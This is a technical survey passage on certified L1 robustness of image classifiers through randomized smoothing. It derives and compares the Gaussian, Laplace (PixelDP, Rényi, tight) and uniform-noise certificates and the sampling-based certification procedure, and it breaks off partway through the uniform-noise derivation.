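# Certified L1 robustness from randomized smoothing with Laplace, uniform and splitting noise

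## How randomized smoothing certifies a prediction, and what an L1 radius means

Randomized smoothing makes a classifier provably resistant to small changes in its input. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. That label's share of the results determines a radius around the image, and a theorem guarantees that no change smaller than this radius can alter the returned label.

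The guarantee depends on how one measures the size of a change. Most work on smoothing pairs Gaussian noise with L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance. Other work uses L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. For L1, researchers first tried Laplace noise, then uniform noise, and later "splitting" noise, which cuts the range of each pixel value into pieces instead of adding anything to the value.

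### Adversarial examples and the case for proof

Neural networks can misclassify altered images that look unchanged to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, used optimization to search for the smallest change that would give a correctly classified image a wrong label of their choosing. They always found one that was hard to see, and they called the altered images adversarial examples. In one set of examples, AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, labelled every altered photograph an ostrich after an average distortion of about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, observed that networks misclassify such images with high confidence, and attributed the weakness mainly to the networks' linear behaviour.

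More recent work has not solved this problem. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that convolutional networks with random weights have adversarial examples very close to their inputs, under mild assumptions on the architecture. For an input with d values, an L2 change of about 1/√d of the input's L2 norm is enough, up to a constant factor, and one step of gradient descent finds it. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports that attacking only the image encoder can change the output text of models that combine images and text.

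In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared how adversarial changes and Gaussian noise affect the classification of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still labeled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Networks therefore tolerate random changes far better than adversarial ones, and smoothing uses their tolerance of random noise to make them robust to adversarial changes.

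A certified defence comes with a proof that no adversarial example exists within some distance of the input. Training a network on adversarial examples and checking that known attacks fail gives no such proof, because another attack might succeed, as Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. Stronger attacks later broke most defences trained and checked this way. Proofs for ordinary networks take a lot of computation. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that exact methods had not scaled past networks of about 100,000 activations, and that smoothing was the only certified defence shown to work on full-resolution ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

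### The smoothed classifier

Smoothing starts from a base classifier f, the ordinary model, usually a neural network. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often under the noise:

g(x) = the label c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c),

where x is the input and ε is random noise. Write p_A for the probability of the most likely label and p_B for that of the second most likely. These are probabilities under the noise. They are not the confidence scores that the network itself puts out: f casts one vote per noisy copy, however sure or unsure its scores are.

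A certified radius r at x is a distance within which the label g(x) is proved not to change. A wrong label can also have a large certified radius, for example when g labels a picture of a cat "dog" by a large majority. The usual measure of success is therefore certified accuracy at r, the share of test inputs that g labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Certified accuracy never increases as r grows.

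In high dimensions, a noisy image is rarely close to the clean one, so training only on clean images does not prepare a network for the inputs it must classify during smoothing. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained the base classifier f on images with the same noise added. The certificate holds for any f, but without this training, the predictions for noisy copies of an image are split among classes, and little can be certified.

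### What an L1 radius allows

Let δ be the attacker's change to the image, with one entry δ_i for each pixel value. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, ‖δ‖₁ = Σ|δ_i|, and the L2 distance is ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σδ_i²). Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, so each of its images has 3,072 values. In the L1 threat model, the attacker may know everything about the classifier and choose any δ whose L1 distance is below r.

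If r is 1, the attacker can change one colour channel of one pixel from 0 to 1 and nothing else, or spread a total change of 1 over many values. Ordinary image files store each value at one of 256 levels (0, 1/255, 2/255, up to 1), and an altered image must also use those levels if it is to be saved as a file. The smallest possible change to a value is therefore 1/255, and a total change of 1 allows 255 such changes. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) makes use of this restriction to fixed levels.

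Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by a single level, which nobody would notice, gives an L1 distance of 3,072/255, or about 12. For an ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels, it is about 590. Published L1 certificates for these datasets mostly concern radii between 0.5 and 4, so they protect against changes to a few values or very faint changes to a few hundred, but not against a faint change to the whole picture.

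The two ways of using a budget of 1 also show how L1 and L2 distance relate. Moving one channel from 0 to 1 gives an L1 and an L2 distance of 1. Moving 255 channels by one level each also gives an L1 distance of 1, but an L2 distance of only 1/√255, about 0.06. L1 distance is never smaller than L2 distance, because squaring Σ|δ_i| gives Σδ_i² plus non-negative cross terms. The two are equal exactly when the attacker changes at most one value.

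### Why noise gives a guarantee

The noisy copies of an image x form a cloud of points around x, and the noisy copies of a nearby image x + δ form the same cloud shifted by δ. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the two clouds largely overlap. The base classifier receives only the noisy copy, so its vote on a point in the overlap is the same whichever image the point came from. A label's vote share can therefore differ between the two images by at most the share of probability outside the overlap.

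With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 0.5 on each value and an L2 change of 0.1, that share is about 8%. A label with 99% of the vote at x therefore keeps at least 91% at x + δ, for any network.

This simple bound is loose because it does not use the label's starting probability of 99%. A tighter certificate comes from finding the lowest probability the top label can have at x + δ, over all base classifiers that give it probability p_A at x. Lee and colleagues state this problem in general form. If that lowest probability stays above 1/2 for every δ within distance r, the label keeps its majority, and r is a certified radius. The Laplace and uniform certificates come from solving the same problem for other shapes of noise.

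The worst base classifier assigns the top label to a set of points that has total probability p_A under the noise around x and as little probability as possible under the noise around x + δ. This set can be built greedily, starting with the points that are most likely under the noise around x relative to the noise around x + δ, and adding points in decreasing order of that ratio until the total probability under the noise around x reaches p_A. The greedy choice is optimal by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on how best to tell two distributions apart from a sample.

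The true network is almost certainly not this worst case, but it is one of the candidates, so its vote cannot fall further than the worst case's. The calculation uses only p_A and the shape of the noise, so it applies unchanged to any classifier. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this property as "model-agnostic".

### The Gaussian certificate

For Gaussian noise the worst case has a simple shape. The ratio between the two clouds' densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst base classifier cuts space in two along a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. At x + δ the worst classifier gives the top label the probability

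Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

In the example above this comes to 98.3%, against the 91% of the simple overlap bound. The expression stays above 1/2 as long as the part in the outer brackets is positive, which gives the certificate of Cohen and colleagues:

r = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

A label with 90% of the vote has a radius of 1.28σ, one with 99% has 2.33σ, and one with 99.9% has 3.09σ. If one also knows p_B, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which reduces to the shorter formula when p_B = 1 − p_A.

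The radius grows in proportion to σ, but a larger σ also means f has to classify noisier images. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

The same result can be read as a Lipschitz bound, which will be useful for other kinds of noise. A function is Lipschitz with constant c if its value changes by at most c times the distance the input moves. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certified networks, explains that under Gaussian smoothing Φ⁻¹(p_A), as a function of the input, is Lipschitz with constant 1/σ in L2 distance for every base classifier. The top label loses its majority only when this quantity reaches 0, so the input has to move by at least σΦ⁻¹(p_A) for that to happen.

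Earlier analyses of the same noise, using differential privacy and Rényi divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are), gave smaller radii. The worst-case analysis has performed best of the three, according to *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certified robustness and actual security. Its certificate is also tight, meaning that no larger radius can be certified from the noise and p_A alone. For any change δ larger than r in L2 distance, some base classifier has exactly the observed vote at x but loses its majority at x + δ. A particular network may well be more robust than its certificate. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case, a smoothed classifier that returns the same label everywhere but whose certified radius at one point is arbitrarily close to zero.

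The formula gives an L2 radius r, but r is also a valid L1 radius, because any change with an L1 distance below r also has an L2 distance below r. Gaussian noise can't guarantee a larger L1 radius, even though the L1 ball of radius r is a much smaller set than the L2 ball. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) lists σΦ⁻¹(p_A) as the tight radius for L1 too. When an attacker changes only one value, the L1 and L2 distances are equal, so the flat-boundary classifier again rules out any radius larger than r. Certifying a larger L1 radius from the same p_A and σ requires a different kind of noise.

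### Certification by sampling

All of this assumes that p_A is known. For a neural network, it can't be computed exactly, because that would require adding up the network's answers over every possible noise vector. It has to be estimated from random draws, and the estimate must err on the low side to avoid overstating the certified radius.

Cohen and colleagues set out the procedure that later work on L1 adopted with small changes. The version of Yang and colleagues first guesses the top label from 64 noisy copies of the image, which it uses for nothing else. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies, counts how many get the guessed label, and uses the count to compute the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A, which replaces p_A in the radius formula. This bound is the value of p_A at which a count this high or higher would have probability exactly 0.001, and it exceeds the true value with probability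 at most 0.001. The procedure uses separate batches because a label chosen for doing well in a sample tends to look better in that sample than it really is.

The procedure sets p_B to 1 minus the bound on p_A instead of estimating it separately. This assumes the worst case, in which all remaining votes go to a single rival. If the bound on p_A is not above 1/2, the procedure abstains and certifies nothing. To avoid abstention, the guessed label needs roughly 50,500 of the 100,000 votes in the second batch. A wrong guess in the first batch is mostly harmless because the wrong label will rarely win a majority in the second.

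This treatment of p_B fails to certify some images that could be certified. Suppose the top label has 40% of the vote and the runner-up 10%, with the rest spread across other labels. The Gaussian formula with both probabilities would give a radius of 0.51σ, yet the procedure abstains. Levine and Feizi point to the resulting gap between the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy and its certified accuracy at radii close to zero. There are two practical reasons for the shortcut. Bounding every label separately would loosen all the bounds, and Cohen and colleagues found that the votes missing from the top label usually go to a single other label.

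For each image, the probability that this procedure issues a false certificate is at most 0.001. Published figures are therefore approximate certified accuracies, though the difference is small. Under Cohen and colleagues' correction, a measured certified accuracy of 50% on 10,000 test images implies a true certified accuracy of at least 49.8%, with 99.9% confidence.

Prediction also relies on samples, which creates a subtler gap. The theorem guarantees which label wins the exact vote, but an attacker may be able to push that vote close to an even split just inside the certified radius. The label still has the most votes, but a procedure that samples a limited number of copies cannot confirm this, so it abstains.

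The draws also take time. On one graphics card of that period, certification took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image. Prediction without a radius is much faster, since 100 draws are usually enough.

Taking more draws raises the largest certifiable radius only slowly. In the best case, all 100,000 copies get the same label. The true p_A may then be 1, but a slightly smaller value could also have produced a unanimous vote. The lower bound is the p for which p^100,000 = 0.001, or about 0.99993. For Gaussian noise, this limits the radius to about 3.8σ for every image, so certified accuracy is zero beyond that. A million draws would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ. Splitting noise allows an exact count of the votes, which removes the sampling error.

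## Laplace noise: from the differential privacy bound to the tight certificate

Laplace noise is the natural first candidate for L1 distance, because its density depends on the absolute value of the noise where a Gaussian's depends on the square. On a single pixel value, the noise z has density

(1/2b)·e^(−|z|/b),

where b is the scale and the standard deviation is σ = √2·b. The density has a sharp peak at zero and heavier tails than a Gaussian. When every pixel value gets its own independent noise, the densities multiply and the exponents add, so the density of the whole noise vector depends only on its L1 norm, Σ|z_i|.

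The first L1 certificate for Laplace noise appeared in 2018 and came from research on database privacy. It is valid, but for images with a near-unanimous vote its radius is too small by a factor approaching two. By the end of 2019, researchers had found the largest radius that can be certified from the noise and p_A. This radius can be derived by making better use of the inequality in the 2018 paper.

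### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics about a database without revealing much about any one person in it. A randomized algorithm M computes the statistic and adds noise, so the same database gives different outputs on different runs. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

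P(M(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(d′) ∈ S).

With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so changing one person's record raises the probability of any outcome by at most about 10%. Someone who sees the output therefore learns little about that record. Post-processing preserves the guarantee, so anything computed from the output is also ε-private. The guarantee weakens gradually as databases differ in more records. If they differ in two, the inequality holds with 2ε in place of ε.

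The usual way to satisfy the definition is the Laplace mechanism, which adds Laplace noise of scale b = Δ/ε when one record can change the published number by at most Δ. The Gaussian mechanism is not ε-private for any finite ε, as *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy* (2024) points out, because the ratio between two shifted Gaussian densities grows without limit in the tails. A weaker definition allows Gaussian noise by adding a small slack term τ to the right-hand side.

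### PixelDP

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues applied the definition of differential privacy to a classifier's input. Their system, PixelDP, treats an image as a database and its pixel values as the records. The neighbouring databases are the original image and the attacked one, and a norm of the attacker's change replaces the count of differing records. Here the definition only limits how fast the output distribution can change as the input changes. It does not protect anyone's privacy, and the network may still leak its training data.

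Suppose the attacker adds a change δ with L1 norm at most r. A noisy copy y has a density proportional to e^(−‖y − x‖₁/b) if it came from x, and to e^(−‖y − x − δ‖₁/b) if it came from x + δ. By the triangle inequality the two norms differ by at most r. The ratio of the densities therefore lies between e^(−r/b) and e^(r/b) at every point y, and adding up over any set of points gives the same limits for the probability of the set. So Laplace noise on the image is ε-private against L1 changes of size r, with

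ε = r/b.

PixelDP does not count votes. It averages the network's scores, which lie between 0 and 1, over the noisy copies, so it needs the inequality for averages. Lecuyer and colleagues get it from the identity E[A] = ∫ P(A > t) dt, with t running from 0 to 1, which holds for any random score A in that range. The event A > t is a set of outputs, so the privacy inequality applies at every t, and integrating gives

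E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A(x + δ)].

Votes are the special case in which the score is 1 for the label the network picks and 0 for the rest, so the averages are the shares p_A and p_B. Lecuyer and colleagues tried votes in an appendix and could certify more images than with scores, because votes push the labels' averages further apart and allow tighter confidence intervals. However, accuracy under actual attacks dropped slightly.

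The certificate uses the inequality twice. At x + δ the top label keeps a share of at least e^(−ε)·p_A, and no other label can have more than e^ε·p_B. The top label stays on top if the lower limit exceeds the upper one, which happens when

p_A > e^(2ε)·p_B.

Putting in ε = r/b and solving for r gives the radius

r = (b/2)·ln(p_A/p_B).

With Gaussian noise the condition becomes p_A > e^(2ε)·p_B + (1 + e^ε)·τ. Scores cannot exceed 1, so the slack τ shifts an average score by at most τ, and the extra term fully accounts for that shift. The robustness guarantee therefore has no probability of failure from τ, although privacy researchers often read τ as the probability that the privacy guarantee fails.

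For noise added to the image, the paper's formula gives Laplace noise a standard deviation of √2·r/ε, which matches a scale of b = r/ε. But its formula for the largest certifiable attack at prediction time leaves out the √2. The resulting radii are correct if σ means the scale b there, but 41% too large if it still means the standard deviation.

### Where PixelDP puts the noise

The noise does not have to go into the image. Because post-processing preserves the guarantee, a designer can add the noise after any layer, provided that no connection carries clean information around it. What counts is how far a change in the image can move the values that receive the noise. The largest such ratio is the sensitivity,

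Δ = max ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₁,

where g is the part of the network before the noise. An L1 change of size r in the image moves the output of g by at most Δr, so ε becomes Δr/b, and the certified radius becomes (b/2Δ)·ln(p_A/p_B).

If the noise is added directly to the image, g is the identity and Δ = 1. Lecuyer and colleagues mostly added it after the first convolution, which slides small filters over the image. This layer is a linear map with matrix W, so changing one input value by 1 changes the output by one column of W. The sensitivity Δ is therefore the largest L1 norm of any column, which for a convolution is a sum of the absolute values of filter weights that act on one colour channel.

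With noise in this position, training can enlarge the weights in front of it until the fixed noise has little effect. This improves accuracy but raises Δ by the same factor as the weights, which voids the guarantee. PixelDP prevents this by rescaling the columns throughout training so that Δ stays at 1. Training without noise would also avoid the problem, but the PixelDP paper reports that it brought certified accuracy close to zero.

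Noise can also be added after a deeper layer, using the product of the preceding layers' sensitivities as a bound. This bound gets looser with every layer, and batch normalization, a common component of image networks, does not seem to allow a useful bound at all. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend placing the noise early. They also removed per-image standardization from their CIFAR-10 network because it makes the sensitivity depend on the image.

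For ImageNet, PixelDP adds the noise after the first convolution of an autoencoder, a small separate network that learns to reproduce its input and can also learn to remove noise. The denoised image then goes to an ordinary classifier. This made it possible to use Inception-v3, a large pretrained network, and fine-tune the combination for 20,000 steps instead of training everything from scratch. PixelDP was the first certified defence to handle a network and a dataset of that size.

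### PixelDP's L1 figures

Lecuyer and colleagues built networks to resist both L1 and L2 attacks, but their headline accuracies are all for L2 distance. Their best-known ImageNet result is a certified accuracy of 59% at an L2 radius of 0.09. They report L1 results only in an appendix, for a single residual network on CIFAR-10.

In that appendix, Laplace noise calibrated for attacks of size 0.1 gave an ordinary accuracy of 90.5% and certified radii of up to 0.22, compared with 88.9% and 0.19 for Gaussian noise calibrated for the same attacks. At a radius of 0.19, certified accuracy was 73% with Laplace noise and 65.4% with Gaussian noise. But when the noise was calibrated for attacks of size 0.3, Gaussian noise was consistently 1.5 percentage points better.

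These radii are small: an attack of size 0.22 can move one colour channel of one pixel by only 56 of its 255 steps. The comparison also uses different noise strengths. For attacks of size L, the standard deviation under the paper's formulas is 1.4L for Laplace noise at ε = 1 and 2.5L for Gaussian noise at the slack of 0.05 that the main networks use. So the appendix is weak evidence about which noise suits L1 distance, and the formula behind it also understates the radius that can be certified.

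### The Rényi bound

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, kept the noise and changed the way of measuring how far apart two distributions are. The Rényi divergence of order α > 1 between distributions Q and P is

D_α(Q‖P) = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_P[(Q/P)^α].

The Rényi divergence of order α averages a power of the density ratio, so a higher order gives more weight to points where Q's density is much higher than P's. As α goes to infinity, the divergence tends to the logarithm of the largest ratio, which is the ε of differential privacy.

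Let P be the labels' shares of the vote at x, and Q their shares at x + δ. If P and Q have different top labels, they cannot be arbitrarily close. Li and colleagues work out the closest possible Q and find that its divergence from P is

−ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2m), with m = ((p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α))/2)^(1/(1−α)).

In this closest Q the two leading labels tie, and the remaining labels keep their proportions to one another. On the other hand, D_α(Q‖P) cannot exceed the divergence between the two clouds of noisy images, because running a classifier on a sample never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. For Laplace noise, the divergence between the clouds tends to ‖δ‖₁/b as α grows, while m tends to the smaller of the two shares, p_B. The label is therefore safe as long as ‖δ‖₁/b stays below −ln(1 − p_A + p_B), which gives the radius

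r = −b·ln(1 − p_A + p_B).

In the limiting case, the probability of every label except the top one grows by the same factor e^ε, and the top label gets the remaining probability.

Li and colleagues state this as a theorem and report no L1 accuracies. Their experiments use Gaussian noise and cover L2 distance and attacks that limit the largest change to any single value. In a simulation, their Gaussian bound was more than twice as large as PixelDP's when p_A and p_B were far apart. On CIFAR-10, they certified 65.6% of test images at an L2 radius of 36/255, about 0.14, with an ordinary accuracy of 80.5%. Part of that result came from stability training rather than the bound. Stability training penalizes the network for producing different outputs on a clean image and its noisy copy.

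### The privacy inequality, applied once

In practice the certification procedure sets p_B = 1 − p_A, and the Rényi formula then becomes

r = −b·ln(2(1 − p_A)).

Teng, Lee and Yuan proved this tight radius in *ℓ1 Adversarial Robustness Certificates* (2019), and Li and colleagues credit them with showing that no larger radius is possible when there are two labels.

The formula above can be derived without Rényi divergence. The labels other than the top one have a total share of 1 − p_A at x. By the privacy inequality with ε = r/b, their total share at x + δ is at most e^(r/b)·(1 − p_A). The top label has a majority as long as this bound is below 1/2, and solving e^(r/b)·(1 − p_A) = 1/2 for r gives the formula. PixelDP already had everything required for this argument in 2018.

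PixelDP loses part of the radius by applying the inequality to the winner as well as the rival. For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, its radius is 1.10b, where e^ε = 3. At that distance, its lower limit for the winner is 0.9/3 = 0.3 and its upper limit for the rival is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, so the certificate stops there. But with two labels the shares must add up to 1, so if the rival has at most 0.3, the winner has at least 0.7. The winner keeps its majority until the rival's upper limit reaches 0.5, at a distance of 1.61b.

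| p_A | PixelDP, (b/2)·ln(p_A/(1 − p_A)) | Tight radius, −b·ln(2(1 − p_A)) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20b | 0.22b | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 1.10b | 1.61b | 1.46 |
| 0.99 | 2.30b | 3.91b | 1.70 |
| 0.999 | 3.45b | 6.21b | 1.80 |

The difference between the differential privacy bound and the tight certificate matters for images that a network classifies consistently under noise, which are the only ones with a large radius. It hardly matters when the top class wins only a narrow majority.

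Yang and colleagues give another short proof, which follows the vote as the input moves. Let q be the combined share of all labels but the top one. A small step of L1 length s changes the Laplace density at any point by a factor of at most 1 + s/b. So q cannot grow faster than q/b per unit of distance. A quantity that grows at a rate proportional to itself grows exponentially at most, and the distance it needs to get from 1 − p_A to 1/2 is

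∫ (b/q) dq = b·ln(1/(2(1 − p_A))).

For an image with p_A = 0.9, the other labels start with a combined probability q of 10%. Moving the image an L1 distance of 0.69b can raise q to at most 20%, another 0.69b to at most 40%, and 0.22b more to at most 50%. In general, ln(q) is Lipschitz with constant 1/b in L1 distance for any base classifier. Φ⁻¹(p_A) has the same role under Gaussian noise.

### Why no larger radius is possible

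As with Gaussian noise, one base classifier that loses its majority at exactly this distance proves the radius tight. A very crude one will do. It looks at a single value of the image, say the first, and returns the top label whenever the noisy value is less than x₁ + t, and some other label otherwise. Laplace noise exceeds a positive threshold t with probability (1/2)·e^(−t/b). Choosing

t = −b·ln(2(1 − p_A))

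makes that probability 1 − p_A, so the top label gets a share of exactly p_A.

If the attacker raises the first value by t and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, the L1 distance is t. The noisy values are then centred on the threshold, with half on each side, so the original class loses its majority. Therefore, no certificate based only on p_A and the noise can exceed t.

The construction hardly depends on the Laplace distribution. The threshold t is the point below which the noise falls with probability p_A. Yang and colleagues prove that this quantile is the tight L1 radius for any noise that acts independently on each value and has a density proportional to e^(−φ(z)), where φ is convex and symmetric around zero. Gaussian noise meets these conditions, which is why its L1 radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

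Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) argue that certificates greatly understate robustness in high dimensions if they cannot rule out a network that decides by comparing one colour channel with a threshold, as no useful network does. These certificates do not account for how the decision boundary curves near the image, and their guarantees fall further below the optimum as the number of input values grows. They attribute this to current certification methods, not to smoothing itself.

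### The likelihood ratio under Laplace noise

Applying the privacy inequality once gives a tight certificate, which is unusual for such a simple bound. The tightness comes from the likelihood ratio, which Teng, Lee and Yuan's proof works with directly.

Let the attacker shift one value by r, and let z be the noise on that value around the original image. The logarithm of the ratio between the density around x and the density around x + δ is

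(|z − r| − |z|)/b.

The log ratio equals r/b when z is below 0, equals −r/b when z is above r, and falls linearly between these values when z is between 0 and r. Its distribution is therefore partly discrete. For a shift of r = b, it takes its highest value for 50% of the noisy copies of x, its lowest value for 18%, and values in between for the remaining 32%. Under Gaussian noise, the log ratio follows a normal distribution, so no single value has positive probability.

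The worst base classifier assigns points to the top label in decreasing order of ratio, starting with z below 0, then moving left to right through the middle, and ending with the points above r. The other labels get the points farthest to the right. If their share 1 − p_A is at most (1/2)·e^(−r/b), these points all lie above r, where every point becomes more likely by exactly the factor e^(r/b), so the privacy inequality holds with equality. This condition is equivalent to r ≤ −b·ln(2(1 − p_A)), so the inequality is exact up to the certified radius and loose only beyond it.

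Written out in full, the lowest share that the top label can have after a shift of r is

- 1 − (1 − p_A)·e^(r/b), if r is at most the certified radius;
- e^(−r/b)/(4(1 − p_A)), if r is larger and p_A is at least 1/2;
- e^(−r/b)·p_A, if p_A is below 1/2.

Privacy researchers study the same function, which they call the trade-off function. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) treats privacy as a test in which an observer sees one output and must decide which of two databases produced it. The trade-off function gives the lowest possible rate of one kind of error for each rate of the other. Replacing the databases with the two images and the observer's test with the base classifier gives the worst-case problem of randomized smoothing.

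So far the attacker has changed a single value, but the L1 budget also allows spreading r over many values. The bound covers this case too, because the triangle inequality made no assumption about how the change is distributed. Spreading the change weakens the attack. If the attacker shifts two values by r/2 each, the ratio reaches its lowest value only when the noise on both exceeds r/2, which happens with probability (1/4)·e^(−r/b), half as often as for a single value. At the certified radius, the other labels no longer fit into that region, so their total share stays below 1/2. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) proves more generally that, for a given L1 budget, every f-divergence between Laplace noise and a shifted copy is largest when the whole shift falls on one coordinate. The f-divergences are a broad family of measures of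 the difference between two distributions, and together they determine the worst-case vote. An L1 certificate from Laplace noise is therefore, in effect, a certificate against changing one channel of one pixel, and it is conservative for attacks that spread the change.

### When the runner-up's share is known

The Rényi radius can be smaller than PixelDP's. This can happen when the votes outside the top label are spread over many labels, which makes p_B much smaller than 1 − p_A. For example, with a top label at 40% and a runner-up at 10%, PixelDP's formula gives (b/2)·ln 4 = 0.69b and the Rényi formula gives −b·ln 0.7 = 0.36b.

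Each argument ignores a different constraint. The Rényi argument limits how much a label's share can grow and assigns the remainder to the winner. In this example, it allows the other labels' total share to grow from 60% to 86%, leaving 14% for the winner. The winner's share would then shrink by a factor of 2.8, but the privacy inequality permits at most 1.43 over that distance. PixelDP enforces that limit but doesn't use the fact that the shares add up to 1.

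The likelihood ratio settles what the best radius is when one knows both shares. Let the worst classifier give the top label all noise values below a threshold t, the runner-up all values above a higher threshold s, and the other labels the strip between them. For p_A above 1/2, the thresholds are t = −b·ln(2(1 − p_A)) and s = −b·ln(2p_B). As the attacker moves the centre of the noise to the right, the top label and the runner-up draw level when the centre is halfway between t and s. This gives

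r = −(b/2)·ln(4·p_B·(1 − p_A)).

For p_A of 1/2 or less, the same calculation returns PixelDP's formula, which is therefore already tight in that case.

| p_A | p_B | PixelDP | Rényi | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.69b | 0.36b | 0.69b |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.97b | 0.92b | 1.06b |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 1.45b | 1.90b | 1.96b |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.10b | 1.61b | 1.61b |

*TSS* (2020), a paper on smoothing against image transformations, also gives the radius −b·ln(1 − p_A + p_B) for Laplace noise on a single parameter, when p_A is above 1/2 and p_B is below it. This radius is valid, but the table's middle rows show that it is not the largest available. The difference has had little practical effect because implementations usually set p_B to 1 − p_A, which makes the Rényi formula equal to the best possible one.

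### Laplace and Gaussian noise at equal strength

To compare the Laplace radius with the Gaussian radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), we set b = σ/√2 so that both noises have standard deviation σ. At p_A = 0.6, the certified radius is 0.16σ with Laplace noise and 0.25σ with Gaussian noise. At 0.9 the radii are 1.14σ and 1.28σ, and at 0.99 they are 2.77σ and 2.33σ. They are equal at p_A of about 0.95, and below that Laplace noise gives a smaller L1 radius than Gaussian noise, even though it is designed for L1 distance.

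The shape of the Laplace density explains this. When a label has a bare majority, the worst-case threshold lies near the centre of the noise, where the density peaks. At equal σ this peak is 1.8 times as high as the Gaussian's, so even a small shift carries many noisy copies across the threshold. When a label is nearly unanimous, the threshold lies far from the centre, and the heavier Laplace tail puts it further out than it would be under Gaussian noise.

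The Laplace distribution's heavier tail also increases the largest radius that a finite number of samples can certify. If the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label, the tight formula certifies a radius of 8.9b, or 6.3σ, compared with 3.8σ for Gaussian noise. PixelDP's formula would certify only 4.8b. Few images reach these limits, but the tight certificate made radii well beyond PixelDP's practical. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, Laplace smoothing certified 61% of CIFAR-10 test images at an L1 radius of 0.5.

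## The certificate for uniform noise

Uniform noise adds to each pixel value a random number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −λ and λ. Its standard deviation is σ = λ/√3. Unlike Gaussian and Laplace noise, which occasionally move a value very far, uniform noise never moves one by more than λ. This limit simplifies the certificate, because the proof reduces to computing the volume of the overlap between two cubes. It also caps the certified radius at λ, even when the vote is unanimous.

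Lee and colleagues proved in 2019 that the certified L1 radius is

r = 2λ(p_A − 1/2).

### Two overlapping cubes

The noise added to each pixel value has density 1/(2λ) between −λ and λ, and 0 elsewhere. It is independent across the d values in an image, so the densities multiply. The noisy copies of x therefore fill a cube of side 2λ centred on x, with density (2λ)^(−d) throughout. The noisy copies of x + δ fill a cube of the same size, shifted by δ.

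The two cubes divide space into four regions, and both densities are constant within each region.

| Region | Density around x | Density around x + δ | A vote for the top label here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only in the cube around x | (2λ)^(−d) | 0 | counts at x only |
| In both cubes | (2λ)^(−d) | (2λ)^(−d) | counts equally at both |
| Only in the cube around x + δ | 0 | (2λ)^(−d) | counts at x + δ only |
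| In neither cube | 0 | 0 | never counts |

The certificate again depends on the worst base classifier, the one that gives the top label probability p_A at x and the lowest possible probability at x + δ. Rearranging the top label's votes within a region changes neither probability, so only the fraction of each region that the top label holds matters. This reduces the search over all possible classifiers to a search over four fractions, one for each region. The fraction outside both cubes has no effect, and the fraction in the region covered only by the cube around x + δ should be zero, since votes there would only raise the top label's probability after the shift.

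Let V be the share of the cube around x that the shifted cube misses. The worst classifier gives this whole part to the top label, because votes there disappear after the shift. It has to place the remaining p_A − V in the shared part, where votes survive. The top label's share at x + δ is then

p_A − V,

or 0 if p_A is smaller than V.

Every label with probability at least V can therefore lose the full V. The simple overlap bound is exact for uniform noise, though it is usually loose for Gaussian noise.

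Yang and colleagues give the matching formula for the other labels. If those labels have a combined share of q at x, that share can rise to q + V at x + δ, up to a maximum of 1. The formula holds for uniform noise on a set of any shape, where V is the share of the set that its shifted copy doesn't cover. The cube matters only for the next step, which calculates V for a given L1 distance.

### How much of the cube an attacker can remove

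The noisy versions of pixel value i run from x_i − λ to x_i + λ. After the attack, both ends move by δ_i, so the two intervals share a length of 2λ − |δ_i|, or nothing if |δ_i| is 2λ or more. As long as every |δ_i| is below 2λ, the shared part of the cubes is a box with these lengths as its edges. Dividing its volume by that of the cube gives the shared fraction, so

V = 1 − Π(1 − |δ_i|/2λ),

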